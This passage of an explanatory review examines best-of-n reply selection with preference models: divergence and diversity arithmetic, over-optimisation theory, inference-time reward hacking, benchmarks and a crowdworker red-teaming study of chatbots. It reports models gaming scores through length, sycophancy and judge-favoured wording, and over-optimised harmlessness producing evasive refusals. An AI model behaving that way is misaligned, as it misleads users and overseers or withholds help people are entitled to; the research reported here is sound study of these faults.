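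Best-of-n compares less favourably on computation. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that keeps drafting until a reply's score passes a threshold. If a quarter of drafts pass, this method needs four drafts on average, the same as best-of-4, but its win rate is 0.875 instead of 0.80. It also moves further from the base model, by 1.39 nats instead of 0.64, and the wait is unpredictable, since one message in ten would need more than eight drafts. The developer must also know where to set the threshold for each message.

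A rare feature of replies can become much more common even when the divergence is small. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a particular fault, such as a made-up statistic, and the preference model scores those drafts above all others. The user then sees the fault whenever any candidate has it, which is for 3.9% of messages at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64.

These results apply to single replies, but in a conversation each chosen reply becomes part of the context for the next set of drafts. The limits on divergence add up over the turns, so a conversation with ten best-of-16 replies can diverge by up to 18 nats from what the base model would have produced with the same user. If the 1% fault is equally likely at every turn, the chance that it appears at least once in ten replies is 10% without selection and, in the worst case, 80% with best-of-16. Selection can make rare good replies more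 likely in the same way.

### What selection cannot reach

Selection can only return a reply that the base model has drafted. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that this rules out little in principle, because a language model usually gives every possible sequence of words some tiny probability. In practice, the reply has to be likely to appear among the drafts the developer generates. By the arithmetic of the cat-name example, a reply that the base model writes once in a thousand drafts appears among 16 candidates only 1.6% of the time, and an even chance of seeing it would take 693 drafts. If the base model gets a fact wrong in nearly every draft, even a perfect preference model would rarely have a correct one to select.

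Best-of-n can make any reply at most n times as likely as before. This limit is a disadvantage compared with training, which can make a rare reply common, but it also provides some protection.

### A worked example of variety

Suppose a user asks for something to do on a rainy afternoon, and 60% of the base model's drafts suggest a film, 30% baking and 10% drawing a map of the neighbourhood from memory. Suppose also that the preference model scores every map reply above every baking reply, and every baking reply above every film reply.

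With four candidates, the user is offered a film only if all four suggest one, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. The probability that no candidate suggests a map is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Subtracting the all-film cases leaves 0.53 for baking. The remaining 0.34 is for the map, which was the rarest suggestion, at 0.1, with a single candidate.

Entropy measures how evenly the suggestions are spread. It is the sum of −p ln p over the three kinds, and it ranges from 0, when everyone gets the same kind, to 1.10 nats, when all three are equally common. The base model's entropy is 0.90 nats. What selection does to it depends on the ranking:

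| Ranking, lowest score to highest | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, baking, map | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Baking, film, map | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Map, baking, film | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

When the score favours rare suggestions, choosing among a few replies makes the mix of suggestions more even. In the first row, entropy stays above the base model's up to n = 5 and falls below it from n = 6, as maps begin to displace the other suggestions. When the score favours the most common suggestion, variety drops sharply almost at once, and at n = 4, 97% of users are told to watch a film.

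The middle row has the same three probabilities and ranking as an example in Beirami and colleagues' paper. The rarest suggestion still scores highest, but swapping the ranks of the other two is enough to make variety fall from the start. So even when a preference model scores unusual replies highly, the chosen replies may not be more varied.

KL divergence is a poor measure of this loss of variety. At n = 4, the ranking with films on top removes nearly all the variety, yet the resulting mix of suggestions diverges from the base model by only 0.41 nats, compared with 0.52 nats for the ranking in the first row. Shifting probability toward an already common suggestion produces only a small divergence.

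All these figures are for repeat diversity; candidate diversity doesn't change. The example exaggerates the effect because the scores of different kinds never overlap. In practice, a good film suggestion might outscore a dull map suggestion, and if scores were unrelated to the kind of activity, selection wouldn't change the mix for any n.

### When the score is wrong

The results above do not assume that the score is accurate, and even a quite inaccurate score can do no harm. Suppose true quality and the preference score both follow normal distributions across the base model's drafts, with a correlation of only 0.5 between them. Measured in standard deviations, average quality then rises half as much as the score, by 0.51 at n = 4, 0.88 at n = 16 and 1.17 at n = 64. Random error of this kind reduces the benefit of selection, but a larger n never lowers average quality.

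Over-optimisation requires errors that are concentrated among the highest-scoring replies. Wahi gives an exact example with five possible replies. The commonest, with a probability of 0.5, is worthless. The best has a quality of 0.9 and a probability of 0.16. But the score ranks two rarer replies above it, one with a quality of 0.4 and a probability of 0.035, and one with a quality of 0.1 and a probability of 0.005. Wahi's figures imply these averages:

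| n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Up to n = 8, selection mostly replaces worthless replies with good ones. Beyond that, it increasingly picks rare replies whose scores are too high. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement throughout the table.

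In Wahi's other example, the common, worthless reply gets the highest score. Average quality falls from 0.31 to 0.05 at n = 4, so it is best not to select at all. The scores in both examples are wrong, but the best value of n differs, and a developer can't tell which situation applies without an independent measure of quality.

### Coverage and regret

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how large the loss can be when the developer knows the average size of the score's errors but not which replies they affect. They consider independent drafts of a reply to one message, and assume that each draft has a true quality between zero and some maximum, taken here to be 1. They measure the preference model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error over the base model's drafts.

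The researchers compare the chatbot with an ideal one that gives better replies. Regret is the difference in average quality between the two. Coverage, C, measures how hard the ideal chatbot's replies are to find among the base model's drafts:

C = average, over the ideal chatbot's replies, of (ideal probability / base probability)

If the ideal chatbot always gives one reply that the base model drafts 1% of the time, C is 100. If it chooses evenly among ten such replies, C is 10. A smaller C means better coverage, despite its name.

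Coverage matters because an average can hide a large error on a rare reply. If the score is off by 0.2 on that 1% reply and exactly right everywhere else, ε is only 0.02. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of using the drafts and scores, there are cases in which regret is at least

¼ × √C × ε

With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, the loss is 0.05. More computing can't remove it, because the scores don't contain the information needed to avoid it.

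For best-of-n, they prove that regret is at most a constant times

C × ln(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

As n grows, the risk of not drafting a good enough reply shrinks, while the risk of choosing an overrated one grows. The second risk contains a factor of √n because, as shown earlier, selection makes a reply at most n times as likely. Selection can therefore multiply the average squared error by at most n, and the square root of that error by at most √n, which is 4 at n = 16 and 8 at n = 64.

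Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed regret falls only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for any method falls in proportion to ε. If the preference model's error fell a thousandfold, the guarantee for best-of-n would improve about a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues show that this gap is real by constructing cases in which best-of-n does no better than its guarantee. The gap nearly closes under a stricter condition, that the ideal chatbot is at most a modest number of times as likely as the base model to give any particular reply.

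They also propose an alternative that avoids the problem. It chooses a reply at random rather than always showing the top candidate, weighting each reply in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff calculated from the drafts. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so extra drafts cannot push its guarantee below a fixed level. With the right setting, the method matches the limit on what any method can achieve, up to a constant. But that setting depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

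These theorems describe worst cases and leave their constants unspecified, so a developer can't use them to decide whether 16 candidates are too many. The guarantee for best-of-n applies only when n is at least a constant times C × ln(1/ε). For the 1% reply with ε = 0.02, that means several hundred drafts or more, far more than chatbots have used. The theory also provides no way to measure the true quality of a conversational reply.

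### Counting wins instead of quality

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* starts from that last difficulty and notes that doubling every score would change the squared error but not which candidate wins. The paper therefore judges a method by its true win rate against the base model. It measures the preference model's error by how often that model misorders two of the base model's drafts, counting half an error when only one of the two rankings, the true one or the preference model's, has a tie.

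On these terms, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If e is the share of pairs the preference model gets wrong, the shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

n × e × ln(1/e) + the ideal chatbot's excess probability at M = n / ln(1/e)

The excess probability is the part of the ideal chatbot's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. If the ideal chatbot always gives a reply that the base model gives 1% of the time, the excess is 1 − 0.01 × M, which reaches zero at M = 100.

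This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because the two theories measure losses differently. The cases where best-of-n does badly on average quality involve rare replies of very high or very low quality, which can change an average a lot but hardly affect a win rate. If selection gives one user in a hundred a dangerous answer, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, the same as if that user had got a dull answer. Win rate is a reasonable goal for helpfulness in ordinary conversation, but a developer concerned with severe harm has good reason to prefer the theory based on average quality.

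The guarantee is also weak at realistic error rates. Suppose a preference model misorders only 1% of pairs, which would be remarkable given how often people disagree. At n = 16, n × e × ln(1/e) is 0.74 before multiplying by the unknown constant, and the largest possible shortfall in win rate is 1. The theorem therefore helps explain why such a simple method is hard to beat, but we cannot use it to certify any particular chatbot.

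Over-optimisation is still possible here, since the error term grows with n. The paper's remedy is to draft n candidates and show one at random from the top n/M. With n = 64 and M = 8, the system would choose among the best eight. No reply could then become much more than eight times as likely as it was without selection, however many candidates the system drafts. The guarantee therefore no longer worsens as n grows, although someone still has to choose M. With many drafts, this is in effect the same as drafting until a reply passes a threshold set at the top eighth of scores. A random choice among the top eight should also vary more from user to user than best-of-64 does, though the paper doesn't study diversity.

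Both theories treat the message as fixed and the drafts as independent. The win-rate paper's results also hold for comparisons with a different chatbot, provided no reply is more than a fixed number of times as likely under that chatbot as under the base model. Neither theory covers a user who reacts to the reply and sends another message.

### Competing score tails

An average error doesn't show which replies the score overrates, and in Wahi's examples the outcome depended on exactly that. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) examines this for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct reply outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. With many drafts, both of these scores come from the upper tails of the score distributions, where unusually high values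 lie.

Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect replies each follow a normal distribution. Moving from one draft to two helps if correct replies have the higher average score. With very many drafts, the averages matter less than the spread, because the highest of many normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If incorrect replies have more widely spread scores, their maximum eventually overtakes. Accuracy then rises at first and later falls toward zero. The crossover comes at roughly

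n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong replies.

The crossover is extremely sensitive to the spreads. Suppose correct replies score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover is at about 23 drafts if the standard deviation for incorrect replies is 1.4, but at about 270,000 if it is 1.2, which is more than any chatbot would generate. The formula is only an approximation for large n, and it gives the point where the two maxima are equal, not where accuracy peaks.

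With other combinations, accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, or dip before it rises. When it dips first, correct replies score worse on average but their scores vary more, so anyone who ran only a small trial of best-of-2 would wrongly conclude that selection is harmful.

Yano and colleagues examined preference-model scores for mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 replies for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct replies scored higher on average, but incorrect ones often had more varied scores, the pattern that leads to a rise and then a fall. Their stopping rule splits the scores seen so far into a higher and a lower group, treats these as correct and incorrect, and estimates the crossover from them. Because the approximation is unreliable for small samples, the rule never stops before 32 replies, so it would have no effect on a chatbot that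 uses 16.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also adjusts selection to how the scores are distributed, but without separating good replies from bad. It rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates, for each message, how many drafts score near the top. When high scores are rare, the method works much like best-of-n. When many drafts score near the maximum, it selects more cautiously, because small scoring errors can then decide the winner.

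Yano and colleagues object that the overall shape of the scores isn't enough, because selection can keep improving even when a message produces many extreme scores, if most of those scores belong to correct replies. This seems right in theory, but a chatbot choosing a reply has only the scores, so any practical rule must rely on a guess about whether the extreme ones belong mostly to correct replies.

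The guess is harder in conversation, which Yano and colleagues leave to future work. A reply to someone who wants to stop taking an antidepressant, for example, is not simply correct or incorrect. The reply with a dead web address may be the nearest equivalent to a wrong answer with widely spread scores, if such replies usually score poorly but occasionally beat all the others.

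## Tests of whether the preference score picks better replies

Experiments can test whether preference models overrate some conversational replies in this way. Typically, researchers generate n replies to the same message, use a preference model to pick one, and have an independent judge rate it. They repeat this with increasing n to see whether over-optimisation sets in, and at what n.

Human judges would be ideal, but plotting such a curve takes a very large number of ratings, so much of the evidence comes from using a stronger model as the judge or from questions with known answers.

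### A larger model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that several later experiments copy. They took a 6-billion-parameter OpenAI preference model, trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred, and trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model then generated candidate replies, one of the smaller preference models selected among them, and the gold model scored the selected reply.

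As n grew, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. It closely followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and the base model's average gold score is set to 0. The researchers calculated the divergence from n with the usual formula. α sets how quickly selection improves replies at first, and β sets how quickly the preference model's errors reduce that gain as d grows. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where selection is no better than showing a single draft.

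d grows very slowly with n, so the position of the peak matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to two invented preference models, a good one whose gain peaks at 1,000 candidates and a poor one whose gain peaks at 16. The percentages are shares of each model's maximum gain.

| n | d | Gain if the peak is at n = 1,000 | Gain if the peak is at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 55% | 83% |
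| 16 | 1.35 | 80% | 100% |
| 64 | 1.78 | 93% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 100% | 37% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 91% | −78% |

With the good preference model, a chatbot that drafts 16 candidates gets most of the available benefit, and 16 is far below the number at which replies start to get worse. Even with the poor model, going from 16 to 64 candidates loses only a tenth of the gain. The risk of worse replies is greatest for someone with a poor preference model and enough computing power to draft a very large number of candidates.

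Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. This makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data.

Larger preference models reached higher gold scores, as did those trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance. The researchers also tried a base model with 6 billion parameters. Its replies were better to begin with and gained less from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A stronger base model therefore doesn't seem to exploit a preference model's errors any faster, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

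Ordinary random errors would only have slowed the rise in the gold score. Its fall means that some errors were concentrated among the replies that the small models scored highest.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using a synthetic judge. The gold model and the small models were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share some mistakes, and any shared mistake counts as quality in the experiment. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want. Real over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than these curves suggest.

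### What more preference data buys

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, and the preference models choosing the replies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each preference model, they drafted 8,192 replies to each of 128 messages and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

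That peak rose with the amount of data, but very slowly:

peak gain = a + b × √(ln M)

On this curve, doubling the data from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 provides only about a tenth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest preference model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the results, while a straight line explained 57%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns.

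The explanation is similar to the one for drafting more candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. If quality is normally distributed, the best of that many replies is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. In the simplified theory, each comparison gives information only about the two replies it compares, so the system cannot beat this limit however it uses the data. Real preference models generalise to replies they have never seen, so it is somewhat surprising that the curve fits them so well.

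The pattern held when the researchers simulated human disagreement, which reversed about a third of the judge's choices. But they increased M by adding new messages, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two messages and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

### What the scores reward by mistake

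The best-known mistake is to favour long answers. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers in the training data are usually better, the preference model may learn that longer is always better, and selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. In other experiments, they saw optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

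A preference score that favors length can pick better replies and still make them needlessly long. Suppose length and quality are unrelated among a chatbot's drafts, both are normally distributed, and the score gives them equal weight. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts then raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations on average, but raises quality and length by only 1.25 each. The typical reply shown is therefore longer than about 89% of drafts.

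*From Curiosity to Caution* includes a school math problem in which Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. One reply works through numbered steps with algebra but halves David's amount instead of Sarah's, so it gets 50 pounds when the correct answer is 100. The preference model ranked this reply first out of 1,000. For a different problem, it ranked a short, correct solution 976th. Both examples are hand-picked, but they show that the appearance of careful reasoning can give a wrong answer a high rank.

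RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists wordy, confident-sounding answers among the typical ways to get a high score without being more helpful. Particular words can also raise scores. Wahi reports that an automatic search for better instructions raised a language-model judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting terms the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at finding defects, which was its actual job. The search rewrote a prompt rather than choosing among drafts, but best-of-n with the same judge would also favor drafts that happened to use those terms.

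Scores can also reward agreeing with the user, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with best-of-n at Anthropic. They first chose among drafts with the preference model behind the assistant Claude 2. They then repeated the selection, adding a request from the user for truthful answers before scoring, which should make the model less likely to reward sycophancy.

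The ordinary preference model consistently selected more sycophantic replies than the modified one. Compared with no selection, its effect on sycophancy was mixed, and it reduced some kinds, such as changing an answer to fit the user's stated belief.

Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that supported a user's false belief over a correct one. This is a problem for experiments with a gold model. If the model was trained on ratings from people who like agreement, it will give higher scores to replies that agree with the user, and the curve will show no problem even as the replies become less honest.

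In a more recent test of cultural knowledge, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited replies about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures, using 100 examples for each (*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*). One edit changed the central cultural fact, which should change the score. The others removed the name of the culture, rephrased the sentences or switched the language, which shouldn't change the score much. The best preference models' scores changed mostly when the fact changed. The weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so using them to choose replies would partly mean choosing by wording.

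### Giving the top score less power

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, one remedy is to rely on them less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies three ways to do this.

The first is soft best-of-n, which draws the winner at random but gives better odds to higher scores:

probability of candidate i = exp(λ × r_i) / Σ_j exp(λ × r_j)

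At λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance of being chosen. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The four replies about introducing a dog to a cat scored 0.2, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.9. D, which gives good advice, has a 52% chance of being chosen at λ = 1 and an 89% chance at λ = 3. If the preference model overrates B, the reply with the dead link, and scores it 2.3, best-of-n always shows B. Soft selection at λ = 1 shows B half the time and D about a third of the time. Soft selection therefore reduces the harm from a wrong score, but it also loses some of the benefit when the score is right.

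The second method, best-of-Poisson, keeps the highest-scoring candidate but varies the number of candidates. For each message, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and drafts that many replies. The developer chooses only μ, whereas soft selection requires choosing both n and λ. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson is almost identical to reweighting all the base model's possible replies by exp(λ × r), which gives the highest average score for a given divergence. At the same average score, the divergences of the two methods differ by at most 0.007 nats.

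The third is to choose a better n. The developer scores a sample of replies twice, once with the preference model and once with a slower but more reliable judge. Since best-of-n changes each reply's probability by a known factor, the developer can use this sample to calculate the average true quality for any n and pick the n where it peaks. The developer can also use the same sample to set λ or μ.

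Khalaf and colleagues state that average quality changes direction at most once as n grows, which would make the peak easy to find, but some patterns of errors make it turn more than once. Suppose the good replies are those scoring in the bottom half or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles. The chance of showing a good reply is then 51% with one draft, 10% with 10, 90% with 1,000 and almost zero with 100,000. Such a pattern may be rare, but a developer should check a wide range of n before trusting the first turning point.

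The researchers tested the methods in two experiments. In the first, they generated 60,000 replies to a single summarisation prompt and deliberately corrupted the score at the top of its range. Even when the score was wrong about only the top 5% of replies, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. A gap is expected at about that point, because 50 candidates have a 92% chance of including at least one overrated reply, compared with 56% for 16 candidates.

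The second experiment used preference models whose errors arose naturally in training. Each had 44 million parameters and trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model. In some runs, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong. The preference models then scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. When quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger, the tuned methods stopped at or near the peak. When higher scores went with lower quality from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

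These remedies avoid the decline but don't improve the preference model. Tuning them also requires some trustworthy judgements, which in both experiments came from a known formula or another model, not from people.

### Penalising unfamiliar replies

*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of individual replies that look unusual. The idea is that a preference model is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data, and choosing from many drafts tends to turn up such text.

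The method works as follows:

1. Draft ordinary replies to a set of training messages.
2. Run them through the preference model and record its internal activations at one layer.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict those activations.
4. For each new candidate, measure how far the prediction is from the real activations. A large error suggests an unfamiliar reply.
5. Subtract a multiple of that error from the preference score, and show the candidate with the highest result.

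The second network needs no human ratings and adds about as much computing as the scoring itself. It had to predict the preference model's own activations for the penalty to help. When the researchers had it predict the outputs of a random network instead, the penalty never improved on the best accuracy of the plain preference score.

They tested up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). In each cell below, the first number is the highest accuracy at any number of candidates (n), and the second is the accuracy at n = 512.

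| Test | Preference score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, even though the network was trained only on GSM8K messages. It raised peak accuracy by only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points. It helped most at large n, where the plain preference score did badly. On BigBench-Hard, when the best of 512 replies was chosen by that score alone, only 1.7% of answers were correct.

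The last column is less favorable to the preference model. On the two harder tests, adding the preference score to the familiarity measure gave worse results than simply choosing the most familiar reply.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt told the model to put its final answer on a marked line, and the researchers found that the penalty favored replies that did so. The long laundry answer didn't, and it fell from first place to 996th. Favoring the format is useful when a program grades the answers, but a person might not care about it.

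It is also unclear how well the method would work in conversation. The researchers expect it to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested it only on problems with correct answers. An unfamiliar reply to a mathematics question is often a mistake, but a user who asks for something to do on a rainy afternoon may want an unfamiliar suggestion.

### Benchmarks that test selection

Another way to avoid over-optimisation is to start with a better preference model, and developers often choose one by its benchmark results. The usual benchmark tests whether the model gives the better of two replies a higher score. But best-of-n is harder for a preference model, because overrating a single candidate is enough to make it pick a worse reply.

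*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests both. It covers 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with messages taken mainly from real conversations with chatbots. Fourteen language models wrote the replies. For each message, GPT-4 listed five features that a good reply should have and then rated every reply on a five-point scale. The researchers used these ratings to make more than 18,000 pairs. They also made best-of-n lists, each with one winner and at least two replies that GPT-4 had rated lower. A preference model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every other reply.

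These are some of the helpfulness results:

| Judge | Pairs correct | Best-of-n lists correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3% | 47.2% |

Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini are general chatbots asked to act as judges, while the other three are preference models. Much of the drop from the first column to the second occurs because a model must get several comparisons right to pass a list. A model that is right about 82% of pairs would rank the best reply above two rivals 67% of the time and above three rivals 55% of the time, if its errors were independent. The list test still adds information that matters for selection, since Starling and Gemini were about one point apart on pairs but almost seven points apart on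 lists. Claude did best on the helpfulness lists but passed only 52% of the harmlessness lists.

When people compared 200 of the pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78% of the harmlessness comparisons. A preference model could therefore score lower for matching human judgment where GPT-4 differs from it, and small differences on the leaderboard may not show which model is better.

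RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, mainly uses a best-of-four format, where a random choice is right a quarter of the time. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,865 items in six categories: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. It covers a narrower range of everyday scenarios than RMB, but its separate scores for factuality and instruction following can help a developer see whether a preference model rewards substance or style.

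### Whether a high rank means better replies

A benchmark is useful here only if the preference models that do well on it also select better replies. Zhou and colleagues checked this by using preference models to select the best of several replies on four other tests, including Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the quality of the selected replies, and more strongly than those of the original RewardBench, which uses only pairs. RMB's best-of-n lists also predicted this quality better than its pairs did. However, the chart of these correlations extends only to 0.6, which suggests a moderate relationship at best.

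Zhang and colleagues ran a more detailed check for cultural tasks. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 items covering ten cultures, and in each item the preference model must pick the one suitable reply among four. The researchers used 20 preference models of varying quality and four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. For each message in three separate cultural tests, a language model drafted 16 candidates and each preference model chose one. One test had fixed answers. For the other two, GPT-4o rated the chosen replies from 1 to 10, and its ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

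The paper describes the link between CARB rank and reply quality as strong. In its published rankings, the rank correlation is between about 0.34 and 0.83 across the 12 combinations of language model and test, with a median of about 0.7. A correlation of 1 would mean that CARB put the preference models in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that its order was no guide to reply quality. M-RewardBench, a translated version of the original RewardBench, showed only weak correlations, so a benchmark seems to best predict how well a preference model picks replies when its tasks resemble the ones the chatbot will face.

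Even a good benchmark can fail to predict how well a preference model picks replies in a particular case. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B ranked second of the 20 preference models on CARB. It also ranked second on one test when choosing among replies from Google's Gemma-2-9B, but 18th on another when choosing among replies from Aya-Expanse-8B.

Rankings also change between benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which was near the bottom of the RMB results above, was the best conventional preference model on CARB. A benchmark can help a developer draw up a shortlist, but making the final choice requires testing the models on the chatbot's own drafts and the kinds of messages its users send.

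## Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness under selection

A preference model that does well on general benchmarks can still choose poorly when being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. It may choose an evasive reply over a good answer, or a dangerous reply that a safety check missed. Researchers have found evidence of both problems, mostly in conversations where the user was trying to provoke the chatbot.

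### The 2022 red-teaming study

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack Anthropic's chatbots. The workers made 38,961 attacks, most of them conversations of one to four turns. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. After each attack they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

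The researchers assigned workers to chatbots at random and didn't tell them which kind they had. There were four kinds:

- a plain language model, given one example conversation
- a model prompted with 14 example conversations to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a best-of-16 system that used the prompted model to draft its candidates
- a model trained by reinforcement learning on scores from the same preference model that ranked the candidates

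Each kind came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The best-of-16 system showed workers the two candidates that scored least harmful, so they still had a choice. This is a harder test than ordinary best-of-16, because the worker could pick the worse of the two.

The best-of-16 system was the hardest to provoke at every model size, by the workers' own ratings. The 14 example conversations made no clear difference. The trained model's replies got better harmlessness scores as the model grew, and at 52 billion parameters they scored as well as the best-of-16 system's replies.

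Those scores are weak evidence, because they came from the kind of preference model that had picked the replies or trained the chatbot. The workers' ratings are more independent, but people disagreed about what counted as a success. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 conversations with two of the other chatbots, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A few workers also made most of the attacks. The main results held after the researchers adjusted for the workers' skill and how harmful their plans were.

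Selection did not make the chatbot safe. In one published conversation, a system that chose the highest-scoring of 16 replies answered a harmful question at first and became reluctant only as the requests got worse.

Ganguli and colleagues believed that the system was hard to provoke because it tended to be evasive. They based this on reading the conversations and did not count the evasions. The task also gave workers no reason to ask harmless questions, so we can't infer from the study how often an ordinary user would have got an evasive reply. Including helpfulness in the preference model's training did not prevent such replies. Ganguli and colleagues call the model's output a harmlessness score, but they explain in a footnote that the model learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

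### Why refusals score well

Bai and colleagues explain in the companion paper how a chatbot can become too cautious. When they trained a model by reinforcement learning, its replies to hostile prompts scored at the top of the harmlessness range in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the ordinary range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and that helpfulness could still improve.

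They think this happened because refusing is easy to learn. To score well on a hostile prompt, a model only has to recognise that the request is harmful and write something like "I can't answer that." A helpful answer requires the model to understand the request and know something about the subject.

The way the researchers collected the data made this worse. A better reply might explain what is wrong with a harmful request and try to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". But raters always chose the more harmful reply to continue the conversation, so the comparisons contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a skilful response, especially after the first turn. In early trials, the researchers had asked raters to pick the less harmful reply while still trying to provoke harm, but some found this confusing and made mistakes.

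These findings concern trained models, and selection works differently. Training can teach a model to refuse nearly everything, but a best-of-n system can return a refusal only if the base model drafts one. A preference model trained on the same comparisons still has the same gap, because those comparisons contain little evidence that people would prefer a careful explanation of the risks to a flat refusal.

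The candidates for one message can include both refusals and answers, in which case the preference scores determine whether the user gets a refusal. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. For each prompt that a model refused when it always took the most likely token, they sampled ten replies at a temperature of 2. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38% of these prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. A temperature of 2 is high, and mixed sets of candidates should be rarer at lower temperatures.

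### Preference models trained on both aims

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied how preference models make that decision. They trained 54 preference models on Anthropic's comparisons, using three sizes each of two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained each size on helpfulness comparisons, on harmlessness comparisons and on both together, using three random seeds for each. They then tested all the models on existing benchmarks.

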